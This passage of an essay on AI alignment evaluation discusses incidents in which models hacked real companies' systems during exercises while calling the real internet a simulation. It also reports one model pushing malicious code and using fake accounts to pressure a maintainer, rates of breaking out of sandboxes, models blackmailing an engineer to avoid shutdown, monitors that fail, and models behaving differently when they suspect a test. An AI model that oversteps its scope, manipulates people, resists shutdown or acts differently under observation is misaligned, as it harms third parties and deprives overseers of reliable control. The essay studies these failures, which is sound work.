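If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the formula for the decision threshold implies that a model should continue only if it is more than about 99.9% sure that the target belongs to the exercise. Researchers later replayed the Mythos 5 run and paused it to ask the model how likely it was that the target was real. The model answered 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. Even 1% is about ten times the 0.1% limit that this harm ratio sets.

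### Why Anthropic called the behavior misaligned

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

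Researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs. But it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there.

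Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful instruction cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 would therefore have done fairly well on a test of whether models obey clear prohibitions. The original exercise contained no such prohibition, because nobody had specified which systems were off limits.

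The models have a partial excuse because Anthropic had given them false information, but a model still has to stop when it sees signs that what it was told may be wrong. People also give AI systems outdated or mistaken instructions in ordinary work, so a model that trusts its instructions over everything it sees will sometimes do harm there too. In the models' favor, Anthropic found that they never pursued anything beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

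### Similar cases elsewhere

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with no misconfiguration involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

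AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

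Other developers also had incidents, so the problem isn't unique to the way Anthropic trains its models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

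### How well one test predicts another

Anthropic makes two arguments about such behavior, both based on how the model is used. It thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack anything. It also found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic built simulated tests to see how far the tendency reached. In one, the model got a hacking exercise it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. In another, it got an ordinary programming, data engineering or system maintenance job that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the sealed environment it was working in.

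| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently on the two tests, which suggests that overreaching is not a single fixed trait. Mythos 5 did badly on both, so someone who wanted it for programming could have taken its hacking result as a fair warning. But Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of these five on the hacking exercise and the highest in ordinary work. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to leave its sandbox in the other test. On these figures, a company could reasonably accept Mythos 5.1 as a programming assistant but refuse to let it run hacking exercises on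 a network connected to the internet.

A third test imitated part of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released models Anthropic tried, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged cheating on tasks, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. They are better for comparing settings than for predicting how often a model will misbehave at work. The comparison still supports testing models separately for each use, because a developer that relied on a single score for overreaching would have been wrong about at least one of these models, whichever test it had picked.

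### Training that fixes the test

A developer that finds a bad tendency in a model will try to train it away, then has to check whether the fix works outside the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

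Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting temptation in dilemmas like those in the test reduced its rate of misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI system also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

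The researchers then used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no actions to take and nothing to tempt it. These conversations improved the test result as much as the larger set had, with about 1/28 of the text. The model also did better on a separate audit.

Publishing the test for a given use is risky because training on test-like situations can fail to improve a model's behavior elsewhere. If a bank tells a developer which 50 situations it will check and the developer trains on them, a pass shows only that the model behaves well in those 50. This may be enough for a very narrow use. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular way of getting around a model's safeguards. But an assistant that handles a bank's email will meet situations that nobody listed, and the training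 may have removed the warning signs from the test without removing the model's tendency to misbehave.

The success of the advice training supports the opposite side, because it suggests that a tendency can improve across settings. If so, good behavior in a situation unlike anything in training is evidence about more than one use. A tester should therefore keep some situations secret and make them quite different from the ones the developer trained on.

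Broad improvements seem to be the exception. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads Anthropic's work on what happens inside its models, so the view is informed, and the company would benefit from the opposite conclusion. If Lindsey is right, a developer has to test an agent that manages servers separately, because good test results in customer service aren't evidence of how that agent will behave.

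*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In that study, AI systems designed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems hadn't used, on audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each of these problems already had public benchmarks. By contrast, before the hacking incidents, Anthropic hadn't been closely tracking the biased reasoning it later found in Mythos 5.

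A model's earlier training also affects how far its later training carries over to new uses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values the models were meant to have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. A buyer who knows only the last stage of a model's training therefore can't tell how the model will behave in a new use.

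Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The tests had covered too few situations in which a model should give up, so they couldn't show how the released version would behave in them.

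### The low risk rating of Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model, tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

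That is a big improvement, but 3.1% isn't obviously low. If a model did this in 3.1% of ordinary tasks, a company that gave it 10,000 tasks would have 310 incidents. The rating makes sense only as a judgment of risk, which also depends on what the model can access, how often it gets the chance to do harm, and whether anything stops it.

Suppose a model oversteps in one of every 20,000 ordinary tasks, or 50 times in a million tasks. If monitoring stops 95% of these oversteps and one in 100 of the rest is serious, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.025, or one in every 40 million tasks. If monitoring stops only 1%, the expected number for the same model is about 0.5, or one in every 2 million tasks, which is about 20 times as high.

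These rates are invented, but Anthropic has found that its monitoring can fail badly. It applied part of the monitoring described in its August risk report to the Mythos 5 hacking run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic has since added other monitors, including some that block actions as they happen and reliably caught this behavior. A customer can therefore rely on the low rating only when using the model with monitors like these.

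The rating also depends on earlier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment risk section for the new model as a "delta", meaning that it covers changes since the previous assessment. This saves time, but any mistaken assumption about deployment in that assessment carries over unless somebody rechecks it.

Outsiders had little chance to check the August report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on high-stakes misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that their review was fairly light and used only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A review like this can find gaps in an argument but can't establish whether the monitors work or whether staff have given a model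 more access than the report assumes.

A company that wants to use Mythos 5.2 should therefore take "low" to apply only under particular conditions. If it plans to let the model change a chemical plant's settings unsupervised at night, the company needs its own assessment.

### When a model suspects a test

An assessment for a particular use also assumes that the model will behave in that use as it did in the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

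A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but frequent suspicion leaves testers with very few observations of a model that believes the situation is real. Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 cases of a test but suspects nothing in only 20 of them. The 500 cases suggest a misbehavior rate below 0.6%. If suspicion affects behavior, only the 20 cases without it are a guide to real use, and they are compatible with a rate of about 15%.

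A model's suspicion that it is being tested could mislead testers, because the model may behave better than usual if it thinks it is being graded, or worse if it thinks nothing is real. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of better behavior, because it scored zero on misalignment tests that it had recognized. Mythos 5 behaved worse. In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise where it took a severely harmful action, it treated at least part of the situation as fake.

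In that exercise, the model correctly concluded that the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation. Their advice seems better, because Mythos 5 wrongly drew the same conclusion when it was on the real internet. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes that a situation is real isn't safe to use where that is hard to tell.

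According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations also disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being tested. The answer matters to anyone choosing a model for a real job, because the effects of better training might carry over to that job, but good behavior put on for a test might not.

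Anthropic publishes figures on how often its models suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a review of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The criticism is fair, because if the model became more careful in those transcripts, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

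A model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter much less if the model behaved the same way whether or not it expected a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, which sets out how Claude should act. To check for this consistency, testers could report results separately for cases with and without signs of suspicion, and try to create more cases without them.

The online shop could also study the model's ordinary work by picking 2,000 past refunds at random and having an employee check them against the orders. The model made those decisions in real use, where it was perhaps less likely to treat the task as a test, and any error the employee finds costs little to correct. The hospital group can't use this method to measure the risk that the model will destroy patient records, because approving a $20 refund gives the model no chance to do so.
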